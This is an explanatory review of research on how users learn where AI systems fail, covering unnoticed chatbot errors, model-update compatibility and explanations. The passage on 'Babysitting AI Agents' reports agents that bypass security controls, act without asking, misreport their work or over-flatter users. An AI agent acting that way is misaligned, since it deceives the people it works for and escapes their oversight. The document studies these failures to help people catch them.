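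The average bid can't show whether participants learned which diagrams the tool got wrong. Suppose one participant saw it fail on the five simplest diagrams and another saw it fail on the five most complex. If both learned the pattern perfectly, the first should bid very little for simple diagrams and almost 50 cents for complex ones, and the second should do the opposite. Over a balanced set of diagrams, their average bids would be the same, and would match those of people who had learned only that the tool fails half the time. Separate bids for simple and complex diagrams would distinguish these cases.

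The pattern was also unusually easy to spot because the errors all fell at one end of a visible scale and participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty. Users have much less evidence of a pattern when a language model fails on a few easy questions scattered among many others. Anthis and colleagues propose that people's reactions depend on how well an AI's strengths match their expectations (*alignment*) and on how certain they are about what it can do (*clarity*). Users can gain clarity about an AI that fails in unexpected places if they have enough experience with it or the failures are conspicuous. The researchers expect that hiding the pattern, for example by making errors depend on unusual characters in a label, would reduce reliance more than putting the errors on easy tasks.

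Some results suggested that easy errors mattered. After five errors, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less if the errors had been on easy tasks. In the whole sample, easy errors also did more to lower expectations of how useful AI would be. Both results come from follow-up analyses, so they need confirmation.

### Errors that draw no reaction

Participants in these experiments saw whether the AI had succeeded, but chatbot users often have to work that out for themselves. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users had agreed to release in exchange for free access. It used another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to classify whether each conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted, for instance by correcting the chatbot or repeating the request.

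It classified 63% of the conversations as failures, including factual errors and answers that missed what the user wanted. In 79% of these failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in another 9% the user reacted to some problems but not others. In one common type, which the researchers call "the confidence trap", the chatbot confidently states something false and the user accepts it. In another, "the silent mismatch", it gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask.

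Users may have noticed some of the failures counted in the 79%, because a person who spots a mistake may close the window without complaining. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so wrote nothing after seeing the answer. In longer conversations, the share of failures without a sign from the user was 50%. AI models also produced the labels. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels in a sample, but they could both make the same mistakes.

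Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. Their invisibility is largely a result of the study's design, because the users had written their messages years before and never saw the new answers. The drop in failures is more informative, although Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own answers as well as the other models'.

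Unnoticed errors distort a user's mental model more than missing feedback would, because the user counts them as successes. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 10% of a user's programming questions and 20% of her history questions. She notices half of the programming errors, because the code doesn't run, but only one in ten of the history errors. She therefore sees it fail on 5% of programming questions and 2% of history questions, and will conclude that it is better at history. In the logged conversations, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to expert users and work that is easy to check.

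### Errors in work done out of sight

Users increasingly hand whole tasks to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or sending emails. The user may see only the agent's report at the end. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents fail the people who delegate to them. One user read that an agent had updated 15 files and later found that it had not changed one of them.

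The researchers then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five types. Users tended to think the more serious types were also harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). The types rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and misreporting what the agent had done. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they were judging written scenarios, so the ratings don't measure how often users catch such failures.

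Users also remembered little of what they had noticed. When asked for an example of an agent failing them, only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. Users who decide what to check from memory may therefore overlook failures they have already seen.

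People who had experienced a type of failure rated it easier to notice and less serious than other people did, and they were more willing to delegate again. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But Mittal and colleagues could count only failures that people knew about. A user whose agent had bypassed a security control without her knowledge would have said this had never happened to her.

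## What happens to the user's mental model when the AI is updated?

A user learns about the errors of one version of an AI. When the developer replaces that version, the new one may be more accurate overall but fail on cases the old one got right, which the user has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who learns over a year that she can trust her readmission classifier on elderly patients. The developer then replaces the 95%-accurate classifier with one that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors and may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

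### When a better model makes a worse team

Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old model is wrong about 50 of them, and she has learned to recognise all 50 and judges them correctly herself. The new model is wrong about only 20, but none of them are among the 50. She keeps overriding it on the 50, where it is now right, and accepts its answers on everyone else, including the 20. If the new model's 20 errors had all been among the original 50, she would have caught every one without changing her habits.

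| | Old model | New model with errors on 20 other patients | New model with errors on 20 of the original 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Team accuracy if the doctor is always right when she overrides | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Team accuracy if she is right 85% of the time when she overrides | 99.25% | 97.25% | 99.25% |

The loss depends on how many of the old model's errors the doctor could recognise. If she recognised a share *q* of them, and was always right when she overrode the model, the team was right on 950 + 50*q* patients. After the update, which makes errors on 20 other patients, the team is right on 980. The update hurts the team only if she used to catch more than 60% of the old model's errors. A doctor who accepts every answer gains the full three points. Few people in the Stall Catchers and StarCraft experiments worked out where their AI failed,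 so many real users may be closer to the doctor who accepts every answer than to the one who knew the old model's errors.

### Local and global compatibility

Bansal and colleagues borrow a term from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Let *h*₁ be the old model, *h*₂ the new one, and *A*(*x*, *u*) true when *u* is the right action for case *x*. An update is *locally compatible* with a user's mental model *m* if, for every case *x*,

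if *m*(*x*) and *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)), then *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

In words, the new model is right wherever the user trusted the AI and the old model was right. An update is *globally compatible* if the same holds whether or not the user trusted the AI:

if *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)), then *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

A globally compatible update is locally compatible for every possible user, but an update can be locally compatible for one user without being globally compatible. Suppose the doctor's colleague overrides the AI on everyone over 80. If the new model's extra errors are all on patients over 80, the update is locally compatible with his mental model, because those errors don't affect his decisions. It is not locally compatible with the doctor's, because she trusts the AI on most of those patients.

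A developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them believes, and a new model that never fails where the old one succeeded is hard to build. Bansal and colleagues therefore measure how close an update comes to global compatibility with a *compatibility score*:

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model got right).

The update that hurt the doctor has a score of 930/950, or 0.979. The one that didn't has a score of 1.

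A score of 0.979 is the lowest that an update from 95% to 98% accuracy can get, even though it looks almost perfect. Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but all 20 errors are new here and the score is still 0.979. It would be 0 only if the new model failed on everything the old one got right. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) noticed in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* that the score can be high for very accurate models even when most of their errors are new. They keep the score under another name and add a second one, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. That share is 0 out of 20 for the update that hurt the doctor and 20 out of 20 for the other.

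Neither score depends on whether the new errors have anything in common. If the 20 new errors all fall on patients with kidney disease, the doctor can learn to override the AI for those patients and bring the team from 98% back to 100%. If the errors are scattered among the 950 patients she trusts it on, she can't tell which cases the AI gets wrong, and the team stays at 98%.

### What players did after an update

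Bansal and colleagues tested updates in the Marvin game by dividing players into three groups. Players judged 150 objects, and at round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Until then, its errors had followed a rule with two conditions, such as "blue and square".

- In one group the rule stayed the same. Accuracy can still rise in this case, for example if fewer objects fit the rule.
- In another, the rule gained a condition and Marvin made no new errors. It might now fail only on small blue squares, for instance.
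- In the third, the rule also grew from two conditions to three, but it now covered objects that Marvin used to get right.

Players who got the compatible update did better than they would have with the old Marvin. Those who got the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old one, even though the new version was more accurate. Team performance dropped at the update, then stabilized as players learned the new rule.

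All three groups received an update, so the "no update" line in these comparisons is an extrapolation. Players might have kept improving with the old Marvin after round 75 or grown careless, but the experiment did not test this.

An incompatible update can be expensive because the game pays 4 cents for accepting right advice and deducts 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. A player who has fully learned the old rule earns 3.2 cents a round. Suppose that after the update all of Marvin's errors fall on objects where she trusts it. If she keeps her old habits, she accepts right advice on 65% of objects and wrong advice on 15%, and her earnings fall to 0.2 cents a round. Once she has learned the new rule, she can earn 3.4 cents a round, only 0.2 more than before the update.

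If she took 45 rounds to learn the new rule, as the player in the published record did with an easy one, and earned 0.2 cents a round while learning it, she would fall $1.35 behind and need another 675 rounds with the better Marvin to make up the loss. This is close to a worst case, because people usually adjust gradually and an update rarely moves every error. But it suggests the time between updates matters as much as the size of the improvement.

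### Training a model to keep its old successes

Developers usually train a new classifier without any reference to the old one. For each training example the right answer *y* is 1 or 0, and the new model gives a probability *p* that it is 1. The standard log loss is

*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Two models with similar average loss can be wrong about different cases, and nothing in the formula favours the one whose errors users already know.

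Bansal and colleagues add a term they call *dissonance*:

*D* = *L* if the old model got the example right, and 0 if it did not.

They then train the new model to minimise *L* + λ*D*, where the developer chooses λ. Suppose λ is 1 and the new model gives a 30% chance of readmission to a patient who was readmitted. The loss *L* for this patient is 1.2. If the old model also missed the readmission, the total stays at 1.2. If the old model predicted the readmission correctly, the total doubles to 2.4. In effect, the method counts every example the old model got right 1 + λ times.

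They also tried two versions in which the new model learns to imitate the old one's probabilities, either on all examples or only on those the old model got right. The version that penalises new errors worked best on all three datasets. They explain that the old model was less accurate and its confidence was poorly calibrated, so a model that copied its probabilities copied those faults too.

To measure how much compatibility ordinary training gives, they trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They did this with logistic regression (a simple linear method) and with a small neural network. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses at random and 1 for one that ranks every positive case above every negative one.

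| Prediction | Method | Old model | New model | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Will a borrower default? | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Will a convict reoffend? | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower default? | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
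| Will a patient die in hospital? | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

A score of 0.40 means the new model fails on 60% of the cases the old one got right. This can happen only if at least one of the models is often wrong. If the old model is right 70% of the time, the new one can be right at most 58% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), even if it corrects every old error. Going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is also a much larger update than most developers make once people are using a system. The low scores therefore show that retraining can greatly change which cases a model gets wrong, but a routine update would probably change them less.

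As Bansal and colleagues raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of predictive performance, and the loss became steep only later. A developer can therefore often make an update more compatible while giving up little performance.

### Errors that move without any reason

Even a model retrained on the same data makes different errors. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of logistic regression models on the same 6,000 credit records, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The models were right about 70.5% of the time, but on average the second model was right on only 94.5% of the cases the first got right. The models had low confidence on most of the cases that changed, but not all. Changes to the old model's high-confidence answers are especially harmful because users are likely to rely on those answers.

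Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. The *negative flip rate* is the share of all cases that flip this way, so

negative flip rate = accuracy of the old model × (1 − *C*).

For the doctor's patients, the share of cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is 0.95 × (1 − 0.979), or 2%. Yan and colleagues use the example of software that sorts a photo collection. After an update, every new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backward to the owner, even if the software makes fewer mistakes overall. She can see these flips because she has the same photos as before. A doctor rarely sees the same patient record twice, so at most she notices that the AI has become less predictable for a certain kind of patient.

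Yan and colleagues trained two identical image-recognition networks from different random starting points. Both were right on 78.3% of test images, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. This implies a negative flip rate, the share of images the first network got right and the second got wrong, of about 5%. Replacing a network from 2012 with a far more accurate one still produced a rate of 3%.

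They then compared ways of reducing the flips when one small network replaced another of the same design. The compatibility scores in the table are calculated from their figures.

| How the new model was built | Error rate of the new model | Negative flip rate | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% | 0.908 |
| Extra weight on examples the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% | 0.918 |
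| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 0.966 |
| Averaging 16 networks, in both the old and the new version | 26.0% | 1.7% | 0.977 |

The method in the second row uses the same formula as Bansal and colleagues' loss, with λ set to 1. It helped very little, and on a second set of images, of plants and animals, it raised negative flips from 7.8% to 11.1%. *Focal distillation* trains the new model to match the old model's outputs on every example, with six times the weight on examples the old model got right. Averaging 16 networks worked best, but running 16 networks for every image takes too much computation for most large systems.

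Imitating the old model therefore helped in Yan and colleagues' experiment but hurt in Bansal and colleagues', probably because the old models differed in quality. In the image experiment, the old model was as accurate as the new one, whereas Bansal and colleagues' old classifier, trained on 200 examples, had little worth copying. Imitation may work better for frequent small updates to a mature system than for replacing an early prototype. It can also reduce accuracy. When a larger network replaced the small one, focal distillation cut negative flips from 4.9% to 2.9% but raised the error rate from 25.9% to 26.5%.

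*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips to security, where an updated model can misclassify deliberately altered inputs that the old model handled correctly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes another training method to reduce them in image classifiers.

The compatibility score is harder to apply to language models, which can answer the same question differently on different attempts. If a model answers each question correctly on 90% of attempts and a tester asks every question twice, the model will correctly answer only 90% of the questions it got right the first time. It scores 0.90 for compatibility with itself, although nothing has changed. A tester has to ask both versions each question many times to separate a real regression from this variation. Many requests,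 such as those for a summary or an email, also have no single right answer to compare.

### When the user's rules are written down

Users sometimes build software that relies on what they know about a model. Srivastava and colleagues describe a finance department that scans receipts with a text-recognition model and checks company names against a list of known fakes, such as "Nlke" and "G00gle". The check works only if the model can distinguish a lower-case L from an I and a zero from an O.

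The researchers simulated an update in which the developers add a larger dataset whose labels confuse these characters a quarter of the time. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%, and on the lower-case L from 77% to 17%. The estimated chance of misreading at least one character in "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%. Accuracy on the capital Z also fell sharply, although the researchers had not changed its labels. The mislabelling was much heavier than a careful developer would allow, but the department would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because the new model was better on average.

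The same team tested Bansal and colleagues' loss on images with mislabelled cars and trucks. The loss improved overall accuracy and compatibility, but accuracy on cars and trucks often stayed below the average. A penalty on new errors can't fully make up for training data that causes them.

### When only the explanations change

An update can change an AI's explanations even when its answers stay the same. For example, two models can give the same answer on a loan application based on different features. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested how people react to this. Workers on Mechanical Turk made a series of decisions with help from an AI that changed halfway through. All workers received the same advice in both halves. Only the new explanations differed between workers, ranging from very similar to the old ones to very dissimilar.

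The researchers thought people might trust the AI less after the update, because the new explanations contradict their mental model, or trust it more, because they take a large change in the explanations as a sign of a large improvement.

In one experiment, people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. In the other, they predicted whether borrowers would default on loans, which most people know something about. The loan experiment had two versions. In one, the early explanations clashed with common knowledge and the later ones could come closer to it. In the other, the explanations started out sensible and could become less so.

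People noticed the changes in both experiments. Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often people followed the AI's recommendations. But in the loan task, people reported more trust and satisfaction when the new explanations matched what they already believed, and less when they did not. This was partly because the explanations affected how accurate people thought the AI was.

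Everyone received the same advice, so the AI's accuracy could not have depended on which explanations a participant saw. Participants who changed their estimates because of the explanations were adjusting their mental model based on something that contained no information about the AI's errors. Participants' behaviour did not change, which is reassuring, but they were not asked which cases the AI would get wrong. The explanations were also simple and changed conspicuously, so people might miss subtler changes in a real system.

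### How often users face a new model

Many updates come without any visible change. *What Lies Beneath?* (2025) studied people who use facial recognition to identify faces in historical photographs, first in an online experiment and then through diaries kept during real use. Users found it hard to notice that the underlying model had changed, and they developed conflicting theories about how it behaved. Testing a new model thoroughly for every specialised use is often impractical, so some updates come with little or no notice.

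New versions of language models reach users quickly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the research organisation Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines many tests, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

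Seven weeks is a short time to learn where a good model fails. At an error rate of 1%, a user needs 299 cases to be fairly sure of seeing even one error, which is almost nine every working day for seven weeks. Few people switch each time the leading model changes, so the count of those changes overstates how often one person has to start learning again. But it also leaves out every update that didn't change which model was leading, including those that users never heard about.

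### Telling users what changed

Developers could let an update change where the AI fails and tell users what changed. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons this may not work. Updates may come so often that experts have no time for repeated training. An update can change a model in so many places that users would have too much to relearn. And it is often impossible to describe the changes in terms people can understand.

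A simple report of accuracy would often leave out what users need to know about an update. Srivastava and colleagues updated a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using extra training data with wrong labels on many of the comedies. With some amounts of mislabelling, accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies. A release note that gave accuracy for positive and negative reviews would have shown only improvements. At one such level of mislabelling, comedies made up 59.5% of the reviews that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, compared with 20% when the labels were clean. Measuring compatibility in this way can therefore help a developer find out what to tell users.

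*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether showing people examples of an update helps them judge it. Its 280 participants trained a simulated agent to collect coloured balls for points on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, a participant corrected some of the agent's moves, and the system replaced the agent with whichever of several ready-made versions best matched the corrections. Except in a control group, participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

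One group watched the agent before and after the update on the board where they had given their corrections. Another group watched it on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. When the update made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, the second group chose correctly 72.7% of the time and the first group 42.0%, so the first group accepted most of the harmful updates. However, the first group was better at judging whether the agent had improved on the board they watched, and felt more strongly that the demonstration showed the effect of their feedback.

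The control group received only a text notice that the agent had changed, and the system adopted every update automatically. They ended with the weakest agents, scoring 8.11 on average compared with 9.77 for people who saw the most different board. Part of that gap exists because the control group couldn't refuse updates. The method also requires knowing the correct score for both versions on every board, since the researchers used those scores to find the most revealing board. Participants had to decide only which agent was better overall, which is easier than learning where the new one fails.

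Suppose the doctor's hospital installs the compatible model, which errs on 20 of the original 50 patients. Her old habits still catch every error, but she keeps working out all 50 cases herself, although the AI is now right about 30 of them. She can skip those 30 only if someone tells her which they are, or if she tests the AI on the 50 again.

Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account by members of Bansal and colleagues' team, recommends explaining the changes when compatibility would reduce accuracy too much. The acceptable reduction depends on the user. Suppose the compatible model is 97.5% accurate and the incompatible one is 98%. The compatible model is better for a doctor who knew all of the old model's errors, because the doctor and the model together stay at 100% from the first day. For a colleague who accepts every answer, the incompatible model is better by half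 a percentage point. A developer who releases one model to both has to decide whose accuracy to protect, and may not know how many users of each kind there are.

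## Does knowing how a system works help people use it?

When developers can't tell users exactly where a new version of a model fails, they can still explain how it works and hope that users infer where it will fail. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, distinguish a *functional* mental model, which covers how to use a system, from a *structural* one, which covers how and why it works. Someone with a functional model of a computer can write a letter on it but may not know what to do when it won't switch on. It is less clear whether a structural model helps people foresee a system's errors. In a study by Rismani and colleagues, people who learned how a writing assistant worked understood it better, but their letters contained more mistakes.

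### Soundness and completeness

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrow two terms from logic to describe explanations of a system. *Soundness* is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system. *Completeness* is how much of the system the explanation covers.

Suppose the readmission classifier gives a patient two points for being over 70 and one point each for high blood pressure, living alone, and an earlier admission in the past year. It recommends the follow-up programme for patients with three points or more. Here are two imperfect descriptions of the classifier.

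- *Sound but incomplete:* "It gives two points for being over 70 and one for high blood pressure, and recommends the programme at three." Every part is true. But a doctor who relied on it would expect no recommendation for a 60-year-old with high blood pressure who lives alone and was in hospital last spring, and he gets one.
- *Complete but unsound:* "It looks at age, blood pressure, living alone and earlier admissions, and recommends the programme to anyone with at least two of the four risk factors." This covers everything the classifier uses but misstates how it combines them. It gives the wrong answer for patients of 70 or under with exactly two of the other risk factors, who have only two points.

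Even a perfectly sound and complete description would cover only the classifier's decision boundary, not its error boundary.

### Teaching people how a music recommender chooses songs

In the 2012 study, 62 people used an internet radio service called AuPair for five days. Users started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs, complaining that a song was too mellow, or telling the system to prefer or avoid descriptions such as "garage rock". Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on these controls. About half had another 15 minutes on how the system worked, including where it got the words associated with artists and how it used them to judge which artists were similar.

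The researchers tested people's understanding after the tutorial and again on the fifth day. Each of six questions described a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and offered four actions. The score was

soundness = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence),

where correctness is 1 or −1 and confidence runs from 1 to 4, so scores could range from −24 to 24.

People who had the extra tutorial scored significantly higher on both days. Neither group's average changed significantly between them, so using the recommender did little to teach people without the tutorial how it worked. It did raise their confidence that they understood the system from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the tutorial group's 5.3 on the last day.

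The researchers asked people whether adjusting the system had been worth the effort and how satisfied they were with the playlists, since only the listener can judge whether understanding the system led to better music. The extra tutorial made no significant difference to satisfaction, and final test scores did not predict it either. The change in a person's score over the five days did predict whether they found the effort worthwhile, but it explained only 7% of the variation between people. Its link with satisfaction fell just short of statistical significance. Average scores barely moved, so some people's scores must have fallen while others' rose, and on a six-question test some of that movement is luck.

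The extra tutorial took 15 minutes, and the taught group did not report a heavier workload. Of its 30 members, 22 ended the study more confident with computers in general, compared with 16 of the 32 others. But the study is weak evidence that a better mental model leads to better control, although Kulesza and colleagues later cited it to support that claim.

### Four ways to explain a playlist

The 2013 study varied the explanations, using a different music recommender and 17 participants. The recommender found the 15 users, out of about 200,000 on the music site Last.fm, whose listening was closest to the participant's, and picked 20 new artists from those they played. It then chose songs by those artists using 100 decision trees, each of which sorted songs by features such as tempo and loudness.

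Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs, read printed explanations, and told a researcher why they thought the system had picked each song. Their mental model score, from 0 to 10, depended on the number of correct statements they made minus the number of incorrect ones.

| Explanation | How it described the choice of songs | What else it covered | Mental model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
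| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 real trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, a chart of the whole process | Three of the four highest |
| Complete but unsound | One rule about a single feature | The same | Second-highest average |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 listeners and the confidence | Mostly near the bottom |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 real trees | 5 listeners | Among the lowest |

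Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. They had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overload people. People who saw the real trees kept returning to those diagrams and looked at the chart of the whole process about half as often as people who saw the single rule. They also expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as everyone else.

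The oversimplified explanation damaged trust. People who received it gave the three lowest trust ratings, and one could not understand why it kept mentioning loudness and never energy. They correctly judged it unsound but wrongly concluded that it left out important information. Even so, they considered the explanations more worth the effort than any other group did.

Each version had only four or five readers, so one or two attentive people could have produced most of these differences. The scoring also favoured the fuller explanations, because each correct statement counted and someone who had just read a chart of the process could repeat it. All 17 participants at some point assumed the system had information it did not, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a complete list of the features it used. This finding does not depend on comparing the groups.

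### A classifier that accepts corrections

Participants in the 2013 study could not act on what they learned. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built a system, EluciDebug, in which the explanation was also the means of correction. It looked like an email program and sorted messages about sport into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. Its method, naive Bayes, gives each topic a score:

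score(topic) = share of labelled messages in that folder × P(*w*₁ | topic) × P(*w*₂ | topic) × …

Here *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the words in the message that the classifier knows, and the topic with the higher score wins.

Suppose the classifier uses 10 words, which appear 40 times in total in the labelled hockey messages and 40 times in the baseball ones. "Puck" appears three times in hockey and never in baseball. The classifier adds 1 to every count so that no word has a probability of zero. The probability of "puck" is then 4/50 for hockey and 1/50 for baseball, so each "puck" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by four. EluciDebug showed users the words behind each prediction, sized by their influence, along with the folder sizes and the resulting confidence. Users could add or remove words, or drag a bar to make a word more important, which in effect raised the number added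 to its count. If a user raised that number from 1 to 5 for "puck" in hockey, its probability would become 8/54, and each "puck" would multiply the odds by more than seven.

The researchers added an undo button so that users would not be afraid to experiment, and marked every change that a correction caused. They also chose a method and a short list of words that people could follow, so the study tested explanations of a model they picked partly because it was easy to explain.

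In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible, starting with 10 labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty of them had the explanations and could correct the words as well as label messages, while the other 37 could only label messages. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of messages filed under a topic that belong there with the share of the topic's messages that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1.

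| | Explanations and corrections | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 when the classifier used all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Mental model score, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| – obvious words, out of 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| – less obvious words, out of 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| – folder sizes, out of 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Each action improved the classifier about twice as much when the person had explanations. People who could only label messages still ended up with a better classifier if it used every word, because they had labelled nearly four times as many. Explanations therefore helped most when labelled examples were scarce.

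The mental model scores are harder to interpret. The researchers gave people 12 short messages, asked which topic the classifier would choose and why, and scored only the reasons. Most of the gain came from less obvious words, but the group with explanations could see a chart of the important words during this test, so some of them may have been reading the answer off the chart.

People with higher mental model scores tended to have better classifiers, though the correlation was modest (0.28). The correlation was calculated across both groups, and the group with explanations did better on both measures, so it might appear even if understanding made no difference within either group. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the new controls.

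### When the mechanism gives the errors away

None of these studies asked people which cases the system would get wrong. To predict an error from knowing how the system works, a user has to work out what the system will answer and know enough about the subject to see that the answer is wrong.

EluciDebug's users could see the words the system relied on, the arithmetic was simple, and they probably knew something about sport. In the researchers' illustration, the word "canadian" was about twice as likely to appear in hockey messages as in baseball ones. Anyone who knows that Toronto has a major-league baseball team could guess that some messages about it would be misfiled as hockey, and could make "canadian" less important before that happened. Predicting these errors helps even someone who could spot each misfiled message at a glance, because finding them all would otherwise mean reading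 1,185 messages.

The formula also implies that a message containing none of the words the classifier knows will go to the topic with more labelled examples, because only the folder sizes are left in the score. A user who has labelled 30 hockey messages and 10 baseball ones should expect every such baseball message to go to hockey. EluciDebug showed the folder sizes in a bar chart with every prediction. Even so, most people in both groups never correctly gave folder size as the reason on the test, although it alone decided the prediction for some messages. People who have the right explanation may still not draw the conclusion that would help them.

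Some researchers would make such inferences easier by using simpler models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) cites evidence that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones in some fields, and mentions point systems short enough to memorise. The readmission classifier with four risk factors is one. A doctor who knows its rule can work out any recommendation in her head and spot any risk she knows about that it leaves out. But she can't foresee errors caused by omitted risks that she doesn't know about.

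### When the mechanism doesn't

Knowing how a system is designed can mislead people about what it does well. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues had people guess a secret word from one-word hints given by WordBot, a neural network that can draw on a large database of common-sense facts. The database includes the facts that Paris is the capital of France and has the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. Someone who knew this would expect WordBot to give good hints for "paris", but its hints were "city", "usa" and "plant".

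The researchers could describe WordBot accurately only after analysing how it played. They found that 35% of its hints about places were bad, compared with 11% of its hints about food. One weakness was predictable from its design, though, because its training data contained no popular culture.

To find out what players believed, the researchers asked 11 people at IBM to think aloud as they played, and sorted 100 of their remarks into ten themes. The most common theme, with 18 remarks, was surprise or distress at an unexpected move. They used the themes to write a questionnaire, which 89 workers on Mechanical Turk answered after playing five or ten rounds. The researchers then compared the half who had won more with the half who had won less.

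The less successful half of the players agreed more strongly than the other half that WordBot remembered earlier games (an average rating of 4.4, against 3.6) and adjusted its hints after wrong guesses (4.6 against 3.9). WordBot never remembers earlier games and rarely adjusts its hints after a wrong guess. The less successful players also overestimated how often it gave opposites as hints. A player who thinks each hint responds to her last guess will misread the next one, so these beliefs could have made some people lose. But losing players may also have looked for a hidden strategy to explain hints that made no sense to them. The more successful players' average ratings suggest that they were unsure rather than well informed, and the two halves did not differ significantly in their beliefs about which topics WordBot knew about. Playing ten rounds instead of five made no significant difference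 to players' answers.

Yan and colleagues' two image networks differed only in their random starting point, yet nearly a quarter of the second network's errors were on images that the first got right. An explanation of the design would be the same for both networks, so even a user who drew every possible conclusion from it could not predict those errors.

Errors that come from training data are hard to infer from a system's design. In Srivastava and colleagues' simulated update, badly labelled data made the software much worse at reading certain characters. Explaining how the software recognises characters in general would not have warned users about this, but describing the new labels would have. For this kind of system, telling users what data the model learned from is probably more useful than telling them how it computes an answer.

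The list of a large language model's billions of weights, together with the arithmetic that combines them, is a complete and accurate description of the model, but no user could work out from it which wording of a sum the model will get wrong. A shorter description, such as that the model was trained to predict the next word of a text, leaves out most of that detail. It might prepare a user for fluent, made-up answers, but she couldn't use it to decide which sums to check.

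### Beliefs about language models

Advice to the public often assumes that learning how AI works will make people rely on it more wisely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users how AI systems work and what they can and can't do. It also proposes plain reports of how a model is likely to behave, since most people don't know what 85% on a standard benchmark means for them. Such reports would directly address where a model fails. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) likewise starts from the expectation that students who know more about AI will check its answers more and depend on it less.

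In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how short videos about language models change people's beliefs and behaviour. Participants watched a video of under five minutes that presented the models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The machine video explained how the models produce text. In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions or remembering things. The machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs.

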